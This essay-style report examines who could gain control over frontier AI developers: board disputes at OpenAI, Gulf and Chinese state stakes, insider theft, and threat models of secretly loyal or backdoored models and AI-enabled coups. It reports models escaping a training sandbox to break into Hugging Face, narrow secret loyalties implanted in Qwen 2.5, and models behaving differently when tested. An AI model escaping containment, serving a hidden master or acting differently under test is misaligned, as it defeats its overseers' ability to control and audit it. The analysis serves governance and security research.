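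### Why good motives are hard to prove

Even sincere and restrained people can look as though they want power for themselves. Ngo (2024), in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power. Examples include raising large sums of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, and favouring people who share its concerns when awarding jobs and grants. He does not accuse the community of selfishness, and says that achieving anything takes some power. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether someone is seeking power for the stated reasons, so they often judge by who gains power. He thinks they are right to be wary, because people so often invent good arguments for what they already wanted.

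Ngo was working at OpenAI when he wrote this, and some readers replied that his employer would benefit if safety advocates had less influence. The criticism illustrates his point, since readers could not verify his motives either. He says that AI companies also seek power, but that the public already expects this of them.

Other readers questioned Ngo's claim that the safety community seeks power more than most other advocacy groups do. One asked whether anyone had checked this against organisations such as the Sierra Club, an American environmental group. Ngo offered no measurements, but argued that safety advocates feel unusual urgency, care a great deal about results and concentrate on elites. Another objection was that the community has no single leadership or budget, and that some of its organisations are at odds with one another. Ngo compared them to Baptists and Episcopalians, whose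 differences look large to them but small to everyone else.

One reply is that someone who asks a government to restrict dangerous AI gains very little personal power if the government agrees. This is a good defence of outside campaigners, but it works less well for someone who then takes a job enforcing the restriction, because that person does gain power, whatever their motive. Ngo made a similar point about proposed safety laws, which he thought would let safety advocates decide which models developers could release.

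Ngo proposes that advocates inform the public, support mechanisms that prevent power from concentrating, and care more about whether decision-makers are competent than whether they already agree with the advocates. A later reviewer, writing on the same page, gives Ngo's post a score of zero, accepting its facts but arguing that American politics would have polarised over AI safety whatever advocates did. That may be true of national politics, but a person seeking a particular position can still earn some trust by accepting limits on it, such as a fixed term or colleagues who can overrule them.

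### The dispute over fellows in Washington

In October 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy was a grant-making organisation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics feared that the fellows would direct politicians' attention to distant catastrophes and away from rules that would restrain AI companies now. Some of those companies had ties to the same network.

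If the aim was influence, the placements were well chosen. Lazzaro (2023) noted in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that the three senators leading on AI legislation under Chuck Schumer each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning an AI licensing system, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Many of the people Bordelon interviewed saw a conflict of interest. The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay for such fellows.

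The Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit that ran the fellowship at the centre of the dispute, describes its purpose differently. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2023), it was founded because technology was changing faster than lawmakers could understand it, and it trains people with technical skills for public service. It still recruits openly. The Horizon Fellowship was taking applications until the end of August 2026 for placements starting in 2027, with one or two years of funding. This makes it hard to call the programme covert, although a voter might still not know who pays a senator's adviser.

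Both accounts fit the known facts. Congress did need technical help, and a donor can meet that need while favouring people who share its view of which dangers matter most. Reporters established who paid the fellows and where they worked, but not that any fellow changed a bill to suit a donor or a company. The fellows were a small part of the industry's presence in Washington. According to Lazzaro, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

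The policies that the wider network supported do not establish its motives either. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, found that most of the capital's new AI think tanks had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and whose donors include Moskovitz. Some of the groups wanted limits on the development of advanced models, which would restrict the leading companies first. This counts against the theory that the groups were working for those companies. A critic could answer that strict rules can help established companies keep newcomers out, as Stigler argued about regulation in general.

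### The accusation against Anthropic

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made that argument against Anthropic in October 2025. He wrote on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups.

Amodei replied in a public statement that Anthropic would rather have one national standard than a patchwork of state laws. He pointed out that California's frontier AI act, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's important customers, so the company has no interest in harming them.

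The exemption is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, since a law that spares small companies is a poor way to keep them out. But it does not rule out a commercial motive. Anthropic already had a safety policy of the kind the act requires, so complying may have cost it less than it cost some of its large competitors, and a reputation for caution can attract customers and staff. Under the definition Wei and colleagues use, proving capture would also require showing that the law worked against the public interest, and Sacks and Amodei disagree about whether it did.

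Sacks's accusation would be easier to judge if Anthropic had given up something that its competitors had not. Its later decision to delay training its next model is some evidence of sincerity, because rivals could use the time to catch up. But Amodei was also calling for laws that would bind those rivals, and a company that wanted such laws for commercial reasons might accept a short delay to make its case more convincing.

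## What can a person decide from inside an AI developer?

A person's power to decide depends on how the company divides up its decisions, and people far below the board make some important ones. In May 2026, models that OpenAI was training found a way to reach the internet from the closed environment meant to contain them. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test of the models on 27 June, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The activity crashed an internal server on 4 July, and staff patched the server and resumed testing three days later. The models then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models had done it. Employees made these decisions, and the public does not know whether the board's safety committee knew of the earlier warnings.

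AI developers' rulebooks mostly cover severe risks, so outsiders have to infer much of what an engineer or a security officer may do alone. That authority varies between companies.

### Directors and investors

A single director has very little power. One member can question managers, ask for documents and dissent, but boards decide by vote, so it takes a majority to replace the chief executive, which is usually the board's strongest power. Boards normally record votes in their minutes, which the public rarely sees.

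OpenAI has two boards, one for its nonprofit foundation and one for the company the foundation oversees. Only the foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. When those directors decide safety and security questions, they may consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, not the shareholders' profits. But in September 2026 the foundation's board members were mostly overseeing themselves, because all of them except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board.

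Kolter testified that his safety committee's questions and requests for more data had delayed model releases, even without a formal decision. A director with an undisclosed interest could do the same, since asking for more information looks like diligence. It would be even easier for such a director to scrutinize a release too little. The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff, so they probably depend on what the company's employees tell them.

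Investors can negotiate a veto, usually over matters such as selling the company or issuing new shares. A veto lets them block a deal, but not start a training run or change how a model behaves. If the contract also includes a board seat, the director who fills it has one vote and owes a duty to the company. Written agreements record these rights, but investors can also apply pressure without leaving a record, for example by hinting in conversation that the next round of funding depends on an early release. OpenAI's investors have less formal power than most, because buying its shares does not give them a say in who sits on the board.

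### The chief executive

A chief executive can do more alone than anyone else in the company. They can usually hire and dismiss senior staff, set deadlines, and decide which teams get the most computing power. Formal safety decisions involve more people, but they do not always have the power to say no. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer shares the final decision but is also an employee. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group and that Google DeepMind make clear who has the authority to decide.

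A chief executive who openly tries to change the rules leaves a record. At OpenAI, executives and several senior officers can propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and the legal department runs the process. Staff must present any material change to Kolter's committee and publish it, with the reasons, within 30 days. The framework gives the committee "oversight" of such changes but does not explicitly require its approval.

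Informal power is harder to trace. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on tampering with AI models, points out that senior leaders can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need, and influence the people who review it. An engineer requesting the same access would have to explain why.

### Research leads and engineers

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes two kinds of decision. Direction-setting means choosing research questions and experiments, while authorisation means approving steps that would be costly or hard to reverse, such as a large training run or a release.

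Research leads set much of their team's direction without asking anyone. They can put their best people on a project or let a line of safety research lapse, but they need approval from above for the largest training runs. Neglect is one of the hardest abuses to prove, because plans and computing budgets record what a team did but contain much less about what it chose not to investigate.

Engineers make smaller decisions, but they work directly on the code and data that shape a model. In a well-run team, a colleague reviews their changes. Engineers also leave a more complete record of their work than anyone else in the company. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* lists logs, training data and code history among the places where deliberate tampering leaves traces. These records help only if somebody reads and understands them. Pistillo and colleagues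 quote a developer's warning that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

### Security officers and heads of safety

A security officer can typically cut off an employee's access immediately and decides what the company monitors, within a budget that others set. Gaps in monitoring can matter a great deal. OpenAI has tools that monitor its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but they were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Security officers cannot release a model, but they may control the logs that would show whether someone else had tampered with one, so a company needs somebody outside the security team to check those logs. OpenAI uses both its own staff and outside assessors to test its security controls.

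The head of safety mostly influences what other people believe. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, the duties included modelling threats, testing models' capabilities and setting risk thresholds, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The person in this position can choose which tests to emphasise and how to describe the results, but the company's leaders decide what to do about them.

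Leaders can also reorganise the job. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes such a change in August 2026, though OpenAI disputes the account. The article also gives an argument for spreading the work out: a central team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them. Under either arrangement, written evidence would make the head of safety harder to ignore. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though the company was still working on the rules.

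### Three ways AI could make a leader more powerful

All these limits depend on other people, who can vote against a leader, refuse an order or tell someone outside. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could replace those people. They worry that a small group could stage a coup, illegitimately seizing control of a state, by using AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They identify three risk factors.

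A workforce of AI systems loyal to a single leader could start with an ordinary business decision. In one scenario, a developer replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers argue that this would hurt productivity. As a result, the system will do things that many of the engineers it replaced would have refused to do.

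Someone inside an AI developer could also give a model a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group against the model's legitimate overseers. A chief executive with obedient AI workers could have them build this into the next model, which could then pass it on to its successors. An army might eventually buy one of these successors without knowing whom it served.

The last problem is exclusive access to the strongest systems. A company might restrict a dangerous model to a few people for good security reasons, and those people could then use it to plan, persuade and hack far better than anyone trying to stop them. Exclusive access would also worsen the other two problems, because outside auditors with weaker AI might be unable to find a loyalty that stronger AI had hidden.

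Forethought considers leaders of AI projects the most likely source of secret loyalties, ahead of foreign states and other employees. Leaders already have authority over the staff and computers, and they can demand unmonitored access by saying it saves time or reduces legal risk. An outsider would first have to get into the project, and a junior engineer, though already inside, would have to do a lot of technical work without colleagues noticing. The engineer might also lose the job to automation before AI made that work easy, while leaders would probably be among the last people AI replaced.

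This ranking measures opportunity, not how many leaders would want to do such a thing. It also gives heads of state and military officials a similar place for coups in general, since they can demand obedient systems too.

Leaders need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work. Even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials, and any of them may refuse an order or report it. A chief executive who wants to tamper with a model depends on employees in the same way, as long as people write the code, prepare the data and run the tests. But people do not always refuse. Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud as an example of unaccountable power, and human employees built the software that cheated the tests. Replacing people with AI therefore removes a check that is unreliable but sometimes works, as when employees speak out.

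### Who might alter a model, and what for

Banerjee and Aarne ask who might secretly alter an AI model for any purpose, not only a coup. They put states first, because states have money, skilled hackers and a record of sabotaging other countries' technology. They rate employees as moderately likely to try. An employee might do it for a foreign government, for ideological reasons or because of a grudge. Terrorist groups are also moderately likely to try but less likely to succeed, while ordinary criminals can make money more easily in other ways.

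Banerjee and Aarne consider executives especially dangerous insiders because few people can restrain them. They also worry about the junior researchers who train models, since these researchers handle the data and weights directly and attract less attention than executives. The threat of prison may deter some of them, but how far the law reaches is uncertain. Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that has tested American computer-crime law against an employee who altered a model using legitimate access.

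The two rankings are compatible. A state may be the most likely to attempt some kind of tampering, while a chief executive would have the best chance of making a series of models loyal to them personally. A state could also work through an employee, so one act of tampering might fall into both categories.

Tampering could achieve several things, which differ in how hard they would be to notice:

- It could make a model worse at its work. Routine performance tests would probably reveal this.
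- It could give a model a consistent political slant. Testers could find this by asking many political questions, although they might disagree about what a neutral answer is.
- It could plant a backdoor, so that the model misbehaves only in particular circumstances. A coding model might write insecure software only for one government, for example. Backdoors are already feasible and can stay dormant during tests.
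- It could create a secret loyalty sophisticated enough for the model to choose its own opportunities to help its master. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most serious danger in the long run.

### Do defenders have the advantage?

Banerjee later argued in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) that a secret loyalty should be easier to defend against than misalignment that arises by accident in training. There are five reasons:

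1. Defenders can imitate the attacker's methods on a model of their own and learn what signs to look for. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, because the methods might leave no useful signs.
2. If attackers use AI researchers to do the work, they have to tell them what to do. Defenders can search people's messages to the AI, which should be easier than understanding everything the AI does.
3. Someone who corrupts one company's model has probably not corrupted its competitors' models, so a government can have several models check one another.
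4. Catching an attacker can stop that person from trying again. Accidental misalignment has no culprit to dismiss.
5. Few people are worth serving in this way. Banerjee estimates about 25 high-priority suspects, such as senior officials and executives, and 500 to 2,000 more if every technical insider counts. Auditors could test a model for loyalty to each of them.

Most of these advantages are weaker against the people at the top. A chief executive may be able to exempt their own messages from monitoring, or dismiss the person who reads them. Catching a foreign state's agent does not stop the state from recruiting another. Having several companies' models check each other works only while the companies are roughly level, and Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one will pull far ahead. Attackers can also study the defences and adapt to them, a problem that does not arise with accidents.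 Testing for loyalty to named suspects depends less on the leaders' cooperation, as long as outsiders run the tests.

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) defines a secret loyalty by what somebody deliberately caused the model to do and whether they disclosed it. One reader of Banerjee's essay questioned whether "loyalty" means anything for a language model, which lacks the continuity of a person. The word may well suggest too much about a model's inner life, but the danger does not depend on the model having one. A model that remembers nothing from one conversation to the next could still favour the same person in all of them.

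### What is possible at the end of 2026

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar said in their April 2025 report that all three risk factors required AI much more advanced than existed at the time, and some of what was missing then now exists.

| What the scenarios need | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI that does most of a developer's technical work | Largely here for writing code |
| AI that sets research directions and approves releases | Early signs for research; people still approve releases |
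| A loyalty that appears only in narrow circumstances | Researchers have built one in open-weight models |
| A loyalty that lets the model choose when and how to act | No public demonstration |
| One leader with sole use of the strongest system | No known case |
| Machines that can replace an army's soldiers | Not here |

The best evidence that a secret loyalty is possible is an experiment by Lamerton and Roger, described in *A research agenda for secret loyalties*. They trained versions of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model, to favour a particular party under specific conditions. Auditors who could only question the models failed to tell them from normal ones. Asking directly about the loyalty never revealed it, even when the auditors knew its general form.

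This seems to conflict with Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), in which Davidson says that such audits could probably catch a secret loyalty today. The two claims may be about different kinds of loyalty. A model that favours someone only in rare circumstances gives auditors little to find, but is also of limited use for seizing power. A model that constantly looks for chances to help its master would be more useful, but would probably reveal its loyalty more often. Auditors also do better with more access. In an earlier experiment, a team found a model's hidden goal after finding the training data that had implanted it.

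Davidson's confidence may not be justified for long. Pistillo and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently during them. They also report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish normal models from some that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

The closest real case to a secret loyalty is Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, users found that it looked up Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and resulted from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, it was not a secret loyalty, because nobody meant to cause it. The case shows that a widely used model can favour its owner without anyone announcing it, and that outsiders can quickly detect a crude version of this behaviour.

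Another obstacle for a would-be usurper is that developers still have no reliable way to make a model pursue exactly the goals they intend. A leader who tried to create a loyal AI workforce might instead get one that only appeared loyal, or one whose strange behaviour alerted everyone else. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* treats this as a possible obstacle but notes that the narrow loyalties researchers have built so far behaved as planned. Even a failed attempt could be dangerous, because it might produce a misaligned workforce.

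### How many people does a leader still need?

Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase as of November 2026, according to Pistillo and colleagues. By August it was leading 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means that it completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve the result. At OpenAI, AI agents did 5.7 days of work for every day a human researcher worked.

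People check very little of this work for safety. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, or one or two in every thousand. People review about 50 of those, or roughly one in every one to two million of all records. Engineers also see some of what their own agents produce, so people see more of the work than these figures suggest.

Nevo's calculation about employees who might steal weights also shows why the number of people who know about a plan matters to a leader. If each of the *n* people who know enough to object has an independent chance *r* of refusing or reporting the plan, the chance that nobody does is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. If *r* is 5 percent, the leader has about an 8 percent chance of meeting no resistance when 50 people know, and about a 77 percent chance when 5 do. The 5 percent is only an illustration, and real employees influence one another,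 so one person's objection may encourage others to object, or one dismissal may silence them.

AI workers could refuse or report the plan too, if the developer had trained them to. But a request that persuades one copy of a model will probably persuade most of the others, so a thousand copies do not provide a thousand independent chances of an objection. Whoever controls the model's training therefore strongly influences whether the whole workforce objects.

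In late 2026, a leader probably could not do all this alone. People still set the overall direction of research and make the main decisions about training and release. The evidence in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* shows that AI agents have taken over such decisions much less than they have taken over writing or reviewing code, though its summary warns that they are increasingly doing so. A leader who wanted to tamper with a model would still have to get past the people who control access to the weights, run the computers, test the model and approve its release.

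When engineers wrote the code themselves, the leader needed at least one of them to understand the tampering and go along with it. Now an AI agent can write the change and another can review it, so it may be enough that the engineers are too busy to look closely, which is easier to arrange than a conspiracy and much harder to prove.

Competition will probably reduce the number of people further. Anthropic has found that its Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input, so every check that a person still performs visibly slows the work. Frontier developers expect that at some point in 2027 or 2028, AI will be able to build its own successors without human involvement.

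## Who has sought control of AI developers through boards, shares and jobs?

Founders and investors have made most of the known attempts to control an AI developer, and have done so fairly openly. Some employees of technology companies have secretly worked for outsiders, but in the cases that reached a verdict, they took information and did not try to change what the company built.

### Elon Musk's attempts to control OpenAI

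Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million over several years. By 2017 the founders thought they needed a for-profit arm to raise enough money and attract researchers, so they had to settle who would control it. Musk testified in 2026 that he had initially sought a majority stake and four of the seven board seats, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*. His four appointees could have chosen the chief executive even if the other three directors objected. He added that his control would have shrunk as OpenAI grew.

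Sam Altman, another founder and now OpenAI's chief executive, told the jury that Musk had first suggested taking 90 percent of the equity and later asked for less, but always for a majority, DW reported. Altman also testified that he had asked what would happen to OpenAI if Musk died, and that Musk had replied that he might pass it to his children, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that Musk had said "people needed to know he was in charge", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

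As defendants in Musk's lawsuit, Altman and Brockman had reason to make him look domineering. But Musk himself testified that he asked for a majority, and the remaining dispute is about how long he meant to keep it.

Musk could not force his co-founders to give him control of OpenAI. His strongest leverage was money, because he was its biggest financial backer, and he stopped funding it. Altman testified that Musk also pushed for a merger with Tesla, his car company (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). The co-founders still refused, and Musk left the board in 2018. OpenAI then replaced his money with much more from Microsoft.

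Musk still had a connection to the board after he left. Shivon Zilis, an executive at his companies, was an OpenAI director in 2022 and kept secret that she had children with him. OpenAI knew that she worked for Musk but learned about the children only when the press reported on them. This was clearly an undisclosed interest, but it does not prove that she voted as he wished or told him anything confidential.

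In February 2025 Musk, who had earlier failed to negotiate control of OpenAI, joined a group of investors in offering $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controlled it. The board unanimously rejected the offer within a week. Musk could not take the offer to shareholders, as a bidder for an ordinary company can, because a nonprofit has none. His lawyers told a court that he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI dropped its plan to convert into a for-profit company, and OpenAI called the bid a sham meant to disrupt a competitor. Even a failed bid could have caused trouble for OpenAI, because it suggested a high price for the control that the nonprofit was then planning to give up.

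Musk had also been suing OpenAI since 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, dismantle the for-profit company, and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. This would have badly weakened a competitor of xAI, which Musk had launched about a year and a half before suing, though it would not have put him in charge of OpenAI.

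After a three-week trial in May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's lawyer said he would appeal. Because the suit was late, the court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The jury also did not consider OpenAI's argument that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire away its employees for a rival AI business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

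All of Musk's known requests were lawful. Founders bargain over shares, investors make unwelcome bids, and competitors sue each other. His co-founders and the board stopped him by refusing, which they could do because he never held a majority of the shares or board seats.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

Four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, but they failed to keep him out. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Nobody seriously disputed their legal right to replace him.

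But the directors had not prepared the people whose cooperation they needed. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computers, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The dismissal had also put in doubt a planned share sale from which many employees stood to make a lot of money. According to press reports at the time, the directors approached Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic and running the combined company, but he declined.

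Altman returned within five days. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined. A law firm hired by the new board found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or OpenAI's finances. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

People still disagree about whether the directors were right. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and given it inaccurate information about safety processes. In the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyers used testimony from Toner, Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, to attack Altman's credibility, as Axios reported. Altman's supporters thought the board had nearly destroyed the company without explaining why.

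There is no evidence that any of the four directors acted for an outsider, so this was a dispute between people who held their positions legitimately. A board can dismiss a chief executive quickly, but it can't make the engineers stay or the main supplier of computers cooperate. Someone who placed allies in a majority of board seats might face the same problem. This limit on a board's power helps protect a company from a hostile board, but it also makes it harder for a conscientious board to remove a chief executive.

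### Microsoft and the Gulf funds

Altman's dismissal as OpenAI's chief executive took Microsoft almost completely by surprise. After he returned, Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board. The seat let it attend meetings and read confidential papers, so it could learn of plans such as a change of chief executive before they happened.

Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, after about eight months. It said the role was no longer necessary because the new board had made enough progress. It also had another reason to leave, since competition authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union were examining its relationship with OpenAI. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but did not control it. That influence came mostly from supplying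 money and computers, and Microsoft kept it after giving up the seat.

Governments in the Persian Gulf have bought into American developers on a smaller scale. The most active buyer is MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. MGX invested in OpenAI in October 2024, in xAI that December and in Anthropic in February 2026. Qatar's state fund has invested in xAI and Anthropic.

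None of these funds is publicly known to have received a board seat or a veto at any of the three companies. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its stake in Anthropic in 2024, another Abu Dhabi state investor bought the largest part, but those shares carried no votes. Anthropic reportedly refused to let Saudi investors bid, citing national security.

American law makes passive stakes easier for foreign investors to obtain. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, can review even a small foreign investment in a company with sensitive technology if it brings a board seat, observer rights, access to confidential technical information or a say in important decisions. The committee can ask for changes, and the president can block the deal. A fund that wants only a return on its money can avoid much of this scrutiny by giving up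 those rights.

In a memo to staff that leaked in July 2025, Amodei explained why Anthropic would seek money from the Gulf after avoiding it. He acknowledged that the hope of further investment could give Gulf funds some soft power over the company, and said that Anthropic should refuse if they asked for more than a financial stake. Nobody has shown that a Gulf fund has changed a decision at an American developer.

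American companies can also gain influence over foreign AI developers. In 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Emirati AI company, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. No Emirati fund is known to have the right to a board seat at a leading American developer.

### China's special management shares

A state can get much more control from a much smaller stake if it sets the terms of the shares. Since about 2020, Chinese state-backed funds have bought stakes of roughly 1 percent in important subsidiaries of several technology companies. Chinese officials call these holdings special management shares, while foreign journalists usually call them golden shares. They come with the right to appoint a director and sometimes the right to veto decisions.

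One of these funds owns 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which makes the video app Douyin and the popular AI chatbot Doubao. The fund appoints one of the subsidiary's three directors. If board seats were proportional to shares, that would require owning about a third of the company. TikTok, the version of Douyin for other countries, has said that the arrangement exists to satisfy Chinese media licensing rules and does not affect TikTok's operations.

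| State investor | Company | Stake | Known rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-backed fund | Main Chinese subsidiary of Weibo, a social network (2020) | 1 percent | One of three directors; veto over some content decisions |
| Chinese state-backed fund | Main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance (2021) | 1 percent | One of three directors |
| United States | US Steel (2025) | One special share | One director; veto over matters such as moving the headquarters |
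| United States | Intel, a chipmaker (2025) | About 10 percent | No board seat; must usually vote with the board |
| Abu Dhabi's MGX | TikTok's American joint venture (2026) | 15 percent | One of seven directors |
| Abu Dhabi's MGX | OpenAI (2024) | Not public | No publicly known board seat |

The size of a stake is a poor guide to how much control comes with it. The US government's share of Intel is about ten times as large as the Chinese fund's share of ByteDance's subsidiary, but it gives the government less say on the board.

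It is harder to tell what the Chinese shares add. China's government can already order a company to remove content, refuse it a licence, or require a security review before it offers a chatbot to the public. A state-appointed director could learn of plans earlier and object before a product exists. That would matter for an AI model, since its behaviour is usually easier to change during development than after release. But there are few public examples of what these directors have done, so their main effect may be to make executives more careful.

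### The American debate over public stakes

In June 2026 President Trump said that the US government might take stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. One proposal was a Public Wealth Fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic was not taking part. Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would go much further, giving the public a half share in each major AI company and using the revenue for direct payments and social programmes. Sanders argued that society as a whole should benefit from AI systems because they draw on humanity's collective knowledge.

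David Sacks, who had left his post as the White House's AI adviser but still chaired the president's council of science advisers, objected strongly. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, reports that he also warned against nationalisation. Sacks, whose own technology investments had raised conflict-of-interest questions, mainly argued that public ownership would speed up the fusion of companies and government and make censorship and surveillance easier. He predicted a "CCP-style social credit system", referring to the Chinese Communist Party, and said that AI would not just moderate posts but "curate reality", according to ANI's *David Sacks Warns Govt AI Control Risks 'CCP-Style' System* (2026).

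The strength of this argument depends on the rights attached to the shares. A 1 percent stake in Weibo came with a veto over content, which supports Sacks. The government's stake in Intel does not support him, because the government agreed to vote with the board. Shareholders do not choose OpenAI's directors, so even a large block of ordinary shares would not change who sits on the board. A fund that only collected dividends would have few ways to control a chatbot's answers.

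Even a fund without votes would create a conflict of interest for the state. Suppose the fund pays every citizen a yearly cheque from the profits of AI companies, and a regulator has to decide whether to delay a profitable model. The government would lose money by being strict, and voters might notice. No single official could resolve this conflict by recusal, because it would affect the whole state.

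### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding's case is the best-documented theft of AI secrets by an employee of a leading developer. Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in May 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal account, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's AI chips, the networking equipment that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. A competitor could have used the files to build better computers for training AI, but would not have obtained any of Google's models from them.

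While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, then founded his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026) describes how he presented his start-up in Beijing in November 2023 at an event run by MiraclePlus, an investment firm that helps new companies. He downloaded the files to his own computer the next month, less than two weeks before resigning.

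Prosecutors charged Ding with one count of stealing trade secrets and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of secret. To prove economic espionage, but not theft of trade secrets, they had to show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. They pointed to his application to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he wanted to help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". They also argued that he intended to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

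In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the theft convictions. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

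Ding received 12 months in prison, although each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

In October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on both Ding's company and MiraclePlus, along with three related Chinese entities. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry objected and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. Sanctions require much less proof than a criminal conviction, so they don't revive the espionage case.

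The facts proved so far show that an engineer stole from his employer to start a business. He had worked at Google for three years before he began stealing, so nothing suggests that he joined in order to steal. There is also no sign that he tried to influence what Google built.

### Saudi agents at Twitter

The clearest precedent for a state using a technology company's employees is Saudi officials' recruitment of two Twitter employees in 2014 and 2015. The officials wanted to identify and locate critics of the Saudi royal family, some of whom posted anonymously. Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's relationships with media organisations in the Middle East. Ali Alzabarah, an engineer, could look up users' email addresses, phone numbers and other private details.

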